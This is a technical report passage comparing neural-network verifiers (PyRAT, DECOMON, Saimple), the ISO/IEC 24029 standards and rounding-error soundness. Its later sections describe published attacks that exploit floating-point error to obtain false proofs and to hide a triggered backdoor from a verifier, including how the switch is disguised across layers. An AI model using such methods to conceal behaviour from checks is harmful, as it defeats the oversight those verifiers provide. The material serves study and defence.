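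so r lies in [−1, 1].

Backward propagation starts from r and substitutes one layer at a time. It first simplifies r = (h₁ + h₂) − h₁ to h₂, then applies the ReLU's linear bounds. The result is 0 ≤ r ≤ −0.5x + 0.5, so r lies in [0, 1]. PyRAT's zonotope also cancels h₁, but its fixed lower slope gives the wider interval [−0.5, 1].

Backward propagation starts at the output, but the lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, which it has not yet computed. It therefore needs what Ducoffe calls an oracle, a separate source of bounds for the input of every nonlinear layer. A forward pass can supply these bounds. Alternatively, DECOMON can treat the layers up to a given ReLU as their own network and run backward propagation on that, repeating this for each nonlinear layer. This recursive version is CROWN proper. Airbus' *decomon.models package* lists seven methods in all.

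| Method | Main calculation | Source of the bounds at each ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| forward-ibp | Constants, forward | Same pass |
| forward-affine | Affine functions, forward | Same pass |
| forward-hybrid | Both, forward | Same pass |
| crown-forward-ibp | Affine functions, backward | Forward pass with constants |
| crown-forward-affine | Affine functions, backward | Forward pass with affine functions |
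| crown-forward-hybrid | Affine functions, backward | Forward pass with both |
| crown (default) | Affine functions, backward | Backward passes through the earlier layers |

*Robustness Verification*, an earlier set of slides (Ducoffe, 2024), compares the two directions. Forward propagation needs no oracle and takes about as much computation as running the network once, but it is less accurate and does not scale to large images. Backward propagation is more accurate, but it takes at least as much computation as a gradient and does not scale to large outputs, such as generated images.

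Both limits come from the number of coefficients. In the affine forward mode, every unit stores two coefficients for each input, or 301,056 numbers per unit for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The computation needed for a single run is therefore a fair estimate for IBP but much too low for affine bounds on images. Backward propagation stores coefficients for each output instead. This suits a classifier with ten classes, but full CROWN treats every hidden layer as an output in turn, so wide hidden layers also slow it down.

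### A bounds model made of Keras layers

DECOMON performs these calculations by building a second Keras model. The user passes the original network to `clone`, which replaces each layer with a DECOMON counterpart that shares the original's weights by default. The second model takes a region and returns bounds. The example network in Airbus' *Getting started* has two inputs and ten ReLU units. Converting it takes one call, and computing each bound takes one more.

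DECOMON converts a Keras network automatically. Keras lets users define a linear operation and its activation function as a single layer, so DECOMON first separates the two. By default, it also makes a final softmax linear, much as PyRAT removes one, so the bounds apply to the scores and not to the probabilities. DECOMON then looks up each layer's type and builds its counterpart. If a layer has no counterpart, DECOMON stops with an error, which is right for a verifier because skipping the layer would produce bounds for a different network.

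Airbus' *decomon.layers package* covers dense and two-dimensional convolutional layers, batch normalisation, dropout, max pooling, and layers that reshape an array. It also covers layers that combine branches of a network, for example by adding, multiplying or concatenating them. The supported activation functions include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax, softplus, ELU and SELU. The package has no recurrent or attention layers, so DECOMON in this form cannot handle a transformer. The network must take a single input array, flattened to one dimension, so an image network has to start with a layer that restores the image's shape.

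The auto_LiRPA library automatically derives linear relaxation bounds for PyTorch networks. DECOMON uses the same family of methods for Keras networks but has its own code for the bounds. This makes it a useful cross-check on α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which both use auto_LiRPA.

### Training a network to have tighter bounds

The bounds model consists of differentiable Keras operations, so Keras can calculate how each bound would change if a weight changed. Users can therefore train the network on its own bounds, a technique called certified training.

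Ducoffe describes how to use DECOMON's bounds to train networks that predict quantities. Each training example comes with a box of nearby inputs and a permitted range for the output. DECOMON computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output over this box. The training loss combines the usual prediction error, a penalty for a lower bound below the permitted range, and a penalty for an upper bound above it.

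The small network shows the effect if its last layer has an adjustable weight w > 0, so that y = w(h₁ + h₂). The upper bound on y over [−1, 1] is then w. If the output may not exceed 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 at w = 1 and shrinks as w falls. But if the training data follow the absolute value of x, the prediction error grows as w moves away from 1. Training therefore leads to a compromise value of w that depends on how heavily the loss weights the penalty and the prediction error, so a more stable network may also be less accurate.

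These penalties cover every input in the box, whereas training on adversarial examples only corrects the errors that an attack finds. The penalties also require new bounds at every training step, so Ducoffe recommends IBP or CROWN-IBP, which need less computation. Certified training doesn't certify a network on its own, because the penalties may not reach zero and inputs outside the training boxes still need a separate proof.

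There is little published evidence for the benefit. Ducoffe trained separate single-output models this way for five troublesome outputs of an Airbus network that predicts structural stress, and reports a fooling rate 5–10% lower than for the earlier models. The fooling rate is the share of test points at which an attack succeeds, so this result doesn't show how many more points DECOMON could prove stable.

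### Input regions and properties

DECOMON accepts several kinds of region, and each needs only a way to minimise an affine function w·x + b over it. For a ball of radius ε around a point x₀, measured in the p-norm, the minimum is

w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the function can drop by 0.7 if each input can move by up to 0.1 independently (p = ∞). It can drop by 0.5 if 0.1 limits the straight-line distance (p = 2), and by 0.4 if 0.1 limits the sum of the sizes of the two movements (p = 1). So the same network can be stable against one kind of disturbance and unstable against another with the same ε.

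Users can also define a region as a polytope by giving its corners, which allows for inputs that vary together. Ducoffe restricts polytopes to networks with few inputs, a sensible limit since even a box has 2^n corners in n dimensions. The 2025 slides also include random noise over a region and cite PROVEN, a method that certifies regions roughly 1.8 to 3.5 times larger than a worst-case analysis does, with at least 99.99 percent confidence. A certification argument would have to present that result as probabilistic, since some inputs in the region may violate the property.

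For classifiers, DECOMON returns an upper bound on any wrong class's score minus the right class's score. A negative bound proves that the region contains no adversarial example. The user can also name labels that the network must never predict in the region, which is useful when only some misclassifications are dangerous.

For networks that predict quantities, Ducoffe lists worst-case variation, overestimation and partial monotonicity (raising certain inputs never lowers the output). Overestimation matters for surrogate models, which imitate a slower physical simulation. Airbus' *Tutorials* use the example of a braking-distance model, where predicting too short a distance would be dangerous. DECOMON can supply the lowest value the network predicts over a region. A proof also needs the simulation's highest value over the same region, which has to come from another source, such as knowledge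 of the physics. For object detectors, the slides mention the local stability of a network that finds runways in images.

### What happens when the bounds are too loose

Linear relaxation is incomplete, so if DECOMON's bounds go beyond what a property permits, the property may or may not hold. Airbus' *AIROBAS*, the page for a pipeline that combines DECOMON with attacks and exact solvers, therefore classes DECOMON as a "yes/maybe" method.

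Users can get tighter bounds by splitting the input box. The functions that bound a network over a box take the number of sub-boxes as an argument, which defaults to one. For the small network on [−1, 3], the single cut that gave PyRAT the true range also gives it here, raising the lower bound under the smaller-area rule from −1 to 0. The documented functions split only inputs, which works poorly for images. DECOMON users need another tool to split ReLUs, as PyRAT can, or to keep splitting until the property is settled.

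### Companion libraries

Several smaller libraries have grown up around DECOMON. *KerasCustom* provides operations that Keras lacks as layers, such as sorting and clipping, and its documentation gives the role of the others:

- JacobiNet computes a network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, as a Keras layer. This could help with monotonicity, since a derivative that never falls below zero in a region proves that raising that input never lowers the output there.
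- Onnx2Keras3 converts ONNX models to Keras, so that engineers can analyse networks from other frameworks.
- Keras2Marabou serves to express verification properties, and its name points to Marabou, one of the exact solvers in Ducoffe's 2024 comparison.

An ONNX network is translated twice before DECOMON computes a bound, first into Keras and then into the bounds model. As with CAISAR, each translation adds code that the user has to trust. Comparing the outputs of the ONNX and Keras versions on many test inputs would catch gross errors in the first translation.

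### Releases and branches

The latest release listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, is v0.2.1, from 26 January 2024. Its only listed change fixes how dense layers share their weights with the original network. DECOMON had depended on TensorFlow until v0.2.0, released four days earlier, which moved it to Keras 3. According to Keras, this version is a complete rewrite that runs on JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch. DECOMON's documentation now mentions both TensorFlow and PyTorch.

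Development has continued since the release. In April 2025 Ducoffe told users to install DECOMON from a branch called "refactor", which also requires JacobiNet and KerasCustom. The default branch of the Airbus repository is still "main", and the online documentation describes that older design, so the refactored version may support different layers. The repository received 12 pull requests in one year after the last release, and the developers merged two of them. Ducoffe also keeps a personal copy labelled "ongoing development for decomon", which has no releases.

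New users therefore have to choose between a numbered release from early 2024 and newer code that the developer recommends but has not released. Anyone who relies on the newer code for a safety argument would need to record the exact commits of DECOMON and the two libraries it depends on.

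## What Saimple measures and how it relates to the ISO/IEC 24029 standards

Airbus publishes DECOMON's source code, and Lemesle and colleagues describe the methods PyRAT uses. Numalis describes Saimple mainly in a brochure, a product page and slides that also serve as marketing. These materials describe Saimple's inputs and outputs in more detail than how it calculates those outputs.

### From a model and a noise to a verdict

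The user supplies a trained model, an input and a definition of the noise the model should withstand. Numalis' product brochure, *Saimple* (2020), lists support for ONNX models and for convolutional, residual and recurrent networks. Numalis' slides also list object detectors and models that aren't neural networks, such as random forests and decision trees. Language processing is still in development.

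The slides describe the noise as a function with an adjustable intensity. Saimple builds one abstract shape that contains every input the noise can produce at a given intensity, then carries that shape through the layers, as PyRAT does. In the slides' example, the result for an airport image is either "guaranteed to classify as runway" or "not guaranteed to classify as runway".

According to Numalis' product page, *Neural network validation*, users can also define their own noise with "classical noising libraries". Such libraries usually produce one altered image at a time, but a proof needs a set that contains all the possible altered images. Numalis doesn't explain how Saimple builds this set from individual images, and the guarantee doesn't cover any altered image that the set leaves out.

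### Dominance between two classes

The brochure lists "dominance graphs" among Saimple's outputs but does not define them. Presumably, a graph shows the range of possible scores for each class, and one class dominates when its lowest possible score is above the highest of every other class.

Take a classifier with two pixels, p and q, and two classes:

runway = 3p + q and other = p + 2q.

At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the scores are 2.2 and 1.4, so the classifier outputs "runway". If each pixel can vary independently by up to δ, the runway score can change by up to 4δ in either direction and the other score by up to 3δ.

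| δ | Runway score | Other score | Runway minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [1.8, 2.6] | [1.1, 1.7] | [0.5, 1.1] |
| 0.2 | [1.4, 3.0] | [0.8, 2.0] | [0.2, 1.4] |
| 0.3 | [1.0, 3.4] | [0.5, 2.3] | [−0.1, 1.7] |

With δ = 0.1, the runway score never falls below 1.8 and the other score never rises above 1.7, so the decision is stable over the whole region. With δ = 0.2, the ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the decision is stable. No input in that region changes the decision, because the dark pixels that give the lowest runway score also lower the other score. With δ = 0.3, the ranges overlap again, and the decision can change, because at p = 0.3 and q = 0.7 runway scores 1.6 and other scores 1.7.

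The last column distinguishes these cases. PyRAT and DECOMON both bound such differences directly, but Numalis doesn't say whether Saimple does. If it only compares ranges, "not guaranteed" covers both the second row and the third. The second part of the 24029 series (ISO/IEC, 2023) separates the two, since it says a formal method yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Engineers need to know which they have, because they need to improve the network if there is a counterexample, but the analysis if the result is inconclusive. Numalis suggests using Saimple's results to direct adversarial attacks, which might find a counterexample.

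As with DECOMON's regions, the result also depends on the kind of noise. Suppose a change in brightness adds the same amount t to both pixels, with t between −0.3 and 0.3. The two score ranges are the same as in the last row of the table, but the difference between the scores is now 0.8 + t. This is always at least 0.5, so the decision is stable.

### Margins around data points

The slides also show a "robustness map", which colours each point of the validation dataset from blue for stable to yellow for unstable. One point is labelled "Delta max: 0.00225", presumably the largest noise for which Saimple can still guarantee the class. In the two-pixel example, comparing ranges would give a delta max of 0.8/7, or about 0.11, although the decision changes only when δ exceeds 0.8/3, or about 0.27. Comparing ranges therefore gives a safe minimum, which a tighter analysis would raise.

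The slide gives no unit for 0.00225, which makes it hard to interpret. If it referred to 8-bit pixels rescaled to between 0 and 1, one brightness step would be 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the region would contain no 8-bit image except the original.

Numalis says Saimple "works directly on whole domains" rather than testing individual points. Any verifier does this, but a region around a data point is only a small part of the domain in which the system operates. ISO/IEC warns that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. Covering five inputs that each range from 0 to 1 would take about 550 billion boxes, each extending 0.00225 either side of its centre in each dimension.

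### What a relevance mask can tell an engineer

ISO/IEC defines relevance as a ranking of inputs by their impact on the output. A relevance mask presumably displays this ranking, or the values behind it, over the input image. In the two-pixel example, the decision depends on 2p − q, so p has twice as much effect as q. The "other" score alone gives p a weight of 1 and q a weight of 2, so q has twice as much effect as p. A mask therefore needs a label naming the output it explains.

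If a network recognises aircraft mainly from the sky around them, a mask that highlights the sky lets an engineer notice this bias and change the training data. Numalis recommends Saimple for finding such biases. The company also used relevance in HEAXPLAIN, a project on simulated air combat, to identify which perceptions a network relied on when selecting how to fly or when to fire. According to Numalis' *Projects Consortium*, the company then developed a method for turning these results into explanations that a person could understand.

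A mask proves nothing about safety, however. If we subtract 0.7 from the runway score in the example, neither pixel's effect changes, so a mask based on those effects looks the same. But the runway score now leads by only 0.1, and the decision can change once δ exceeds about 0.033, an eighth of the previous limit. Someone also has to judge whether the highlighted pixels make sense, and a network with a sensible-looking mask may still give wrong answers for nearby inputs.

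A timestamped record of Saimple's explainability tests can show an auditor which analyses a team ran and when, but it can't show that the network or the analysis is correct. Numalis therefore claims too much on its product page when it says that documentation from these tests ends up "proving the traceability and correctness of your work".

### From numerical code to neural networks

Numalis says it has developed skills in code synthesis and in static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Much of this carries over from avionics code to neural networks, because bounding a numerical program's values for all its inputs is similar to bounding a network's outputs.

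The DGA, the French defence procurement agency, paid for the transition. Its CALVINN project, which ran from 2018 to 2020, aimed to define the first tools for analysing neural networks with formal methods. Experts from Thales, MBDA, Safran, Renault and other companies took part. The DGA also funded HEAXPLAIN and FM-VNN, in which Numalis and the metrology laboratory LNE studied how resistance to noise relates to accuracy in networks that segment satellite images. Numalis describes the aims of these projects but gives few results.

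The brochure, product page and slides do not name the abstract domain that Saimple uses, such as intervals or zonotopes. They also don't explain how the tool treats rounding, either in its own calculations or in the network's, even though Numalis began with numerical accuracy. Numalis says it has published more than 40 scientific articles, and those or Saimple's manuals may contain the missing details.

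Rounding is particularly important for a figure like delta max, because the search for the largest provable δ ends where the gap between the two score ranges has almost closed. At that point, even a tiny rounding error could turn an unproved case into a "guaranteed" one. In the example with δ = 0.1, the ranges are 0.1 apart, so a tiny error makes no difference. Numalis has worked on a related problem in RAHW, a project on keeping networks robust when they move from floating-point to fixed-point arithmetic on specialised chips, but the project description doesn't mention Saimple's own arithmetic.

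### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series has two published parts and one in draft. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2021), gives background on existing methods for assessing robustness. Part 2, an international standard published in August 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC circulated a draft of it for comment in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and voting closed on 28 April 2026.

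Part 2 describes a formal assessment in three steps. The assessor builds a model that captures all the system's possible behaviours, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to check whether the system meets it. The method can be a solver, abstract interpretation or model checking, so a team could use Saimple, PyRAT or DECOMON for the last step.

Much of the work comes before any tool runs. Part 2 requires the domain, meaning the set of inputs the network is intended for, to be determined by clearly defined attributes. For a face-recognition system, these might include a minimum face size and a range of camera angles. Part 2 recommends that the description be sufficient for the system to do its task and that the training data be representative of the data the system will receive in use. It also requires anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well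 with noisy inputs to state a stability property.

The assessor can ask whether the variation in the output stays under a threshold, or how large the stable domain is, which delta max seems to measure. Part 2 also covers relevance, reachability (whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states) and sensitivity (how much the output varies when the inputs change). A note to the definition of sensitivity seems to contain a mistake. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when a change in the input is informative, whereas the 2022 draft stated this correctly.

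The standard applies throughout a system's life, including deployment, when engineers may move a network to different hardware. At that point, a change of arithmetic or a reordering of calculations can affect robustness. The draft of Part 3 refers to Part 2 for details of these changes and would add statistical checks of both. It would also require tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, which for a camera system might include low light together with sensor noise.

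### Numalis' part in writing the standards

Numalis says in its brochure that its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, leads the ISO/IEC 24029 series and that the company is "in charge of the topic of neural network robustness" within the responsible subcommittee. A company profile on the World AI Cannes site describes him only as "an editor" of the series. He had a large part in the drafting by both accounts, but ISO/IEC credits Part 2 to a joint technical committee working with its European counterpart, not to Numalis. A draft went to a vote in 2022.

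The slides list Saimple's new metrics as stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, which are the four properties in Part 2 of the standard. The product page, written before the standard was finished, said Saimple would be "the very first tool to natively implement the standard", and that may well be true. But Saimple's maker helped choose the properties, which helps explain the close fit and makes it weak evidence of the tool's quality.

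### Does Saimple ensure compliance?

In two slide decks, Numalis refers to the ISO/IEC 24029 standards as ones "which Saimple ensures compliance with". This claim has to rest on Part 2, because Part 1 is a survey of methods with little to comply with, and Part 3, which covers statistical methods, was still a draft in April 2026.

Even there, "ensures" is too strong, and "supports compliance" would be easier to defend. Saimple can calculate whether a classification is stable under a given noise and record the result in an audit report, but engineers have to judge and justify whether that noise resembles real conditions, such as a foggy approach, and whether the training data represent future flights. A team could use Saimple correctly on a badly chosen domain and still fall short of the standard.

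Part 2 also sets out a method for assessing a network but has no clause on qualifying the software that performs the assessment, so a team can conform to it with an unqualified tool. A team using α,β-CROWN, for example, could have defined its domain carefully, stated the right property and documented each step, and the tool would still have reported false proofs because of the bug that Zhou and colleagues found.

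The compliance claim also concerns a different regulatory route from the one aircraft makers follow. Numalis makes it while explaining the EU AI Act, which relies on harmonised standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. These bodies adopted Part 1 as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). They list a European version of Part 2, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, as in development, but the last recorded stage dates from January 2023, so the listing may be out of date.

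Numalis also advertises that Saimple is listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. According to the catalogue's disclaimer, the tools in it "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD", so the listing does not replace an independent evaluation.

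## Rounding error, GPUs and quantised networks

The calculations in the last three sections used exact real numbers. A computer stores most numbers only approximately, and this affects both the verifier and the network in the product. A claim that a verifier is sound can therefore mean any of three things:

- **Sound for real arithmetic:** the proof covers the network as a mathematical function, with every sum and product exact.
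- **Sound for a floating-point program:** the proof covers a particular list of rounded operations, in a given order and number format.
- **Sound for the deployed binary:** the proof covers the machine code on the target hardware, after compilers and libraries have made their own changes.

### One sum in two orders

A sum of three numbers shows how these claims differ. Float32, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24 (16,777,216) it can store only even whole numbers, so 2^24 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them. The standard rule, rounding to nearest, rounds this tie down to 2^24. Calculating (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 in float32 therefore gives 0, although the exact answer is 1.

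A verifier can account for its own rounding error with directed rounding, also called outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval for 2^24 + 1 is then [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 gives [0, 2].

| Calculation | Exact result | Float32, rounding to nearest | Float32, outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 | 1 | 0 | [0, 2] |
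| 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) | 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

Both intervals contain 1, so both are sound for real arithmetic. But [1, 1] excludes 0, which a machine returns if it calculates in the first order. If the property requires a result of at least 0.5, a verifier that uses the second order will prove it, even though a product that uses the first order violates it.

Outward rounding covers a floating-point program if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and format, because rounding to nearest always gives a result between those of rounding down and rounding up. Extending the proof to the deployed binary also requires evidence that the compiler and the mathematical library preserve that order.

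Parallel hardware can group the terms of a sum in many ways, as Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. A verifier would have to cover every grouping that could occur, and there are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers two at a time.

### PyRAT's sound mode

PyRAT's sound mode is meant to establish the first of the three claims. Lemesle and colleagues define the network by its real-number operations, and PyRAT uses the most pessimistic rounding for each one. It replaces a result x with a range that contains x and has floating-point numbers as its endpoints.

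The band around a ReLU shows why this is necessary. For an input between −1 and 2, the upper edge of the band is (2/3)x + 2/3, which should pass through the point (2, 2). In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding to nearest makes 2/3 too small by about 4 × 10^−17. The computed line passes about 10^−16 below that point, so the band doesn't contain the whole ReLU graph. Rounding the constant term up by enough makes the band contain the whole graph again.

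An error of 10^−16 rarely matters by itself unless the margin of a proof is close to zero, as it is at Saimple's delta max. But errors accumulate over the many operations in a network.

The sound mode works only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to make the analysis faster. PyRAT's four verdicts don't show which mode was used, so a team that keeps the results as evidence should also record the mode and the hardware.

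Even in sound mode, PyRAT accounts only for rounding errors in its own calculations, not for those in the product. This matters most when the two use different number formats. If PyRAT calculated in 64-bit floating point and the product in 32-bit, a single rounding error in the product could be about 500 million times larger than those PyRAT allowed for.

### What PyRAT loses on a GPU

CEA-List names GPU parallelisation as one of PyRAT's optimisations, and Lemesle and colleagues recommend it for large networks. On a GPU, however, PyRAT uses PyTorch, which cannot change the rounding mode. PyRAT therefore computes all bounds with rounding to nearest, so a lower bound may be slightly too high or an upper bound slightly too low.

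The limitation comes from the library rather than the GPU. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) mentions other verification frameworks that use directed rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. PyRAT could in principle do the same, but CEA would have to write or adopt GPU code that controls rounding.

Most bounds computed on a GPU are probably still correct, but nobody has shown how large the rounding errors can be. Large networks, such as image classifiers, need a GPU most, and each of their outputs depends on many more rounded operations. The arithmetic behind a proof for a small control network is therefore likely to be more reliable than the arithmetic behind a proof for a camera system.

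A team could reduce the problem by using the GPU only to search for multipliers and ways to split the verification task. PyRAT would then recheck each final piece on a CPU in sound mode. The Lagrangian dual bound suits this well because it holds for any nonnegative multipliers, including ones from an unreliable search. Lemesle and colleagues don't describe such a workflow, and rechecking could take a long time if the search produced millions of pieces.

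### What Airbus and Numalis disclose

Airbus' introduction to DECOMON doesn't mention rounding. When DECOMON's bounds model runs on PyTorch, it faces the same obstacle as PyRAT on a GPU. Its bounds could still be sound if it widened each one by a margin for rounding error, but the documentation describes no such margin. Unless an inspection of the code shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that DECOMON does not control rounding. In that case, the bounds it computes are not guaranteed to be sound, even though its formulas are sound for real arithmetic.

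How much rounding error matters depends on the output. If DECOMON bounds a braking distance in metres, an error of a millionth of a metre is harmless, and engineers will want a much larger safety margin anyway. In a classifier, an equally small error could change which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

Numalis' brochure, product page and slides don't cover rounding either, so a customer would have to ask which of the three claims a "guaranteed" result from Saimple supports, and for which number format.

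### Attacks on honestly trained networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors can produce false proofs for ordinary networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the property into a mixed-integer problem and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. They used two small convolutional networks, one that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and one that classified small colour photographs (CIFAR10). From each dataset they took 32 images around which MIPVerify had proved the network robust.

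The attack first darkens an image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness. It then uses MIPVerify's output to find the nearby image at which the network comes closest to changing its decision. Finally, it makes random changes to the pixels, each no larger than 2 × 10^−7, until rounding errors in the running network change its decision. The network assigns the resulting image a different class, even though the image lies inside the region that MIPVerify had verified as safe.

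Jia and Rinard repeated the attack for five ways of computing a convolution, because each one rounds differently. They found a counterexample in 82 of 320 cases.

| How the network computes convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
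| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate, accounts for 32 of the 82. The number of successes also understates the problem, since many attempts failed only because MIPVerify ran out of time before the attack had found an image close enough to the boundary.

A proof is supposed to cover every input in the region, and these counterexamples show that the proofs did not. They are weaker evidence of danger in operation, because an image has to lie extremely close to the edge of what the verifier can prove, and real inputs will seldom do so by chance.

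Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, the incomplete method that DECOMON uses by default. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the limit of robustness, which protected it from this attack.

### Attacks with specially built networks

That protection disappears if the attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network with a unit that should always output zero, and set its bias as high as this condition allowed. The network compares the unit's output with a constant score of 10^−7. CROWN proved that the unit never activates, so the constant should always be the higher score. When the network ran, rounding errors pushed the unit's output above 10^−7 and changed the class. The attack worked for all five ways of computing convolutions.

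The attack exploits a common shortcut. A ReLU that is always active does nothing, so a verifier can merge the layers on either side of it into one set of weights. The merged layer gives the same result in real arithmetic, but its rounding errors differ from those of the separate layers in the deployed network. Later layers can amplify this tiny difference to a normal size, so the final scores need not look suspicious.

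Zombori and colleagues hid a working backdoor from MIPVerify. Their network contains a unit that adds 1 to two huge numbers that cancel, much like the sum in the table above. The network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. The solver may add it earlier, lose it to rounding and get 0. If so, MIPVerify analyses a network in which the backdoor is always off.

They tested 500 settings for one parameter of this network and 17 sizes for the huge numbers, from 2^54 to 2^70. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer in every combination with all three solvers. A weight of 2^54 would stand out to anyone who inspected the network, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the average weight is about 6.5. Even at the smallest size, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with all three solvers on between 92 and 99 percent of these disguised networks.

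They then added the switch to an existing digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer by one digit. Every test image is black at that pixel, and the verified region allowed changes of up to 0.1, so every region contained images that trigger the backdoor. The true error rate was therefore 100 percent, but MIPVerify reported 4.38 percent, the same as for the original network.

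Both groups exploited faults in the verifier's calculations or simplifications. In 2025, researchers exploited the deployment environment instead, designing classifiers that behave properly at full precision but swap their two classes in a particular environment. Verifiers that are sound for real arithmetic cannot detect the swap, because it doesn't occur there.

Such a network could use the sum in the table, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, as a switch, with 1 for normal behaviour and 0 for malicious behaviour. The sum is always 1 in real arithmetic, but always 0 on a machine that adds in the written order.

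### Would the attacks work on these three tools?

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify and CROWN, and Zombori and colleagues ran their main experiments on MIPVerify. None of these experiments involved PyRAT, DECOMON or Saimple, so the effect of the attacks on these three tools has to be inferred from how each one works.

PyRAT's sound mode should withstand the backdoor because outward rounding always keeps the hidden switch's true value, 1, inside the bounds. PyRAT might return "unknown", but it should not prove that the switch is off. The exception is its hybrid zonotopes, which depend on an external mixed-integer solver, as MIPVerify does. PyRAT also lacks this protection on a GPU.

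The sound mode does not reliably protect against the deployment attack. If PyRAT calculated in the same order as the deployed product, its bounds would be [0, 2] and it would detect the switch. In the other order, its bounds would be [1, 1] and it could prove a property that the product violates.

DECOMON is probably vulnerable to Jia and Rinard's second attack. When it works backward through a network, it multiplies the weights of successive layers together, which changes the rounding in much the same way as merging the layers. Its code is separate from the version of CROWN they tested, so confirming this would take an experiment. Numalis has published too little about Saimple to support a prediction.

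An aircraft manufacturer that trains its own networks has little reason to fool its verifier. Networks built to fool a verifier matter more when a supplier delivers a trained network and a proof of robustness, and the manufacturer or the authority must decide whether to accept them.

### What the remedies cost

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, for example 0.1 when the requirement is 0.09999, gives no guarantee against rounding error. The error may be larger than the added margin, especially if someone has designed the network to enlarge it.

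Zombori and colleagues propose changing each weight at random by up to a billionth of its value, so that the two huge numbers in the backdoor no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise it makes the backdoor visible, and in their test the verifier then found it for 98.3 percent of the test images. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11 percent. The only significant overhead is repeated verification runs, but the method only defends against this particular attack.

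Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but it is likely to be very slow, and every step that prepares the problem for the solver would have to be exact too. The proof would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

A more practical option is to add a margin that holds for every order of addition. When a machine adds n numbers in float32, standard error analysis limits the error to roughly

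(n − 1) × 2^−24 × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values).

For 2^24, 1 and −2^24, this margin is just over 4. Widening [1, 1] by that much gives about [−3, 5], which includes the 0 from the first order. The margins make the bounds looser. A unit that adds 1,000 products, each no larger than 1, needs a margin of about 0.06, and later layers can enlarge it. A verifier that adds such margins could prove properties of a floating-point program without knowing the order of its sums. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for certificates based on a limit on how fast an output can change.

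The margin covers ordinary sums of products, but not Winograd convolutions, which rearrange the products themselves, or a chip that uses a less precise format. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying, even for sound verifiers, what the program that runs the network must do.

Tsao and Talbot propose JET, a tool that combines directed rounding with a search that runs on a GPU. They report that, in a preliminary test on one benchmark from the 2025 competition, JET produced sound results while several leading verifiers produced unsound ones. JET calculates with intervals, which lose the dependencies that zonotopes keep, so it tightens its bounds by splitting and by working backward from the property. It also stops processing a box narrower than 10^−6, so the verdict can be unknown.

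### Quantised networks

Jia and Rinard suggest another remedy, which is to restrict activations to multiples of one step size and weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. If this combined step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. For example, steps of 1/16 and 1/64 give a combined step of 1/1,024, so the method tolerates errors of up to about 0.00049.

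Quantised networks use low-precision numbers to save memory and computation. An int8 network stores weights and activations as whole numbers from −128 to 127, with scale factors that convert them to ordinary values. Hardware usually adds the products as 32-bit integers, which is exact in any order unless the total overflows, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 1.

In a quantised network, the difficulty lies in the conversions between layers, where the program rescales each sum, rounds it to a whole number and limits the result to the int8 range. Quantisation also changes the weights, so a proof about the original floating-point network doesn't apply to the quantised one.

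Quantisation can break a property that held for the original network. For example, an output that adds four inputs, each between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 0.26, is never more than 1.04, so it satisfies the property "at most 1.1". If quantisation allows only multiples of 0.1, each weight becomes 0.3, the largest output becomes 1.2, and the property fails. Int8 quantisation has finer steps, but network layers add more inputs than this example does. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to multiples of 1/127, a sum over 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 can shift by as much as 3.9.

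PyRAT can analyse the quantised network directly. Lemesle and colleagues added support for int8 arithmetic and for QGemm, an operation that multiplies quantised matrices, during work with Airbus on a collision-avoidance network. PyRAT also has a rule for Cast, the operation that converts a number from one format to another. If every value in the input range converts to the same whole number, the output is that number. Otherwise PyRAT adds a noise symbol:

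cast(x) lies in x + 0.5εₘ₊₁.

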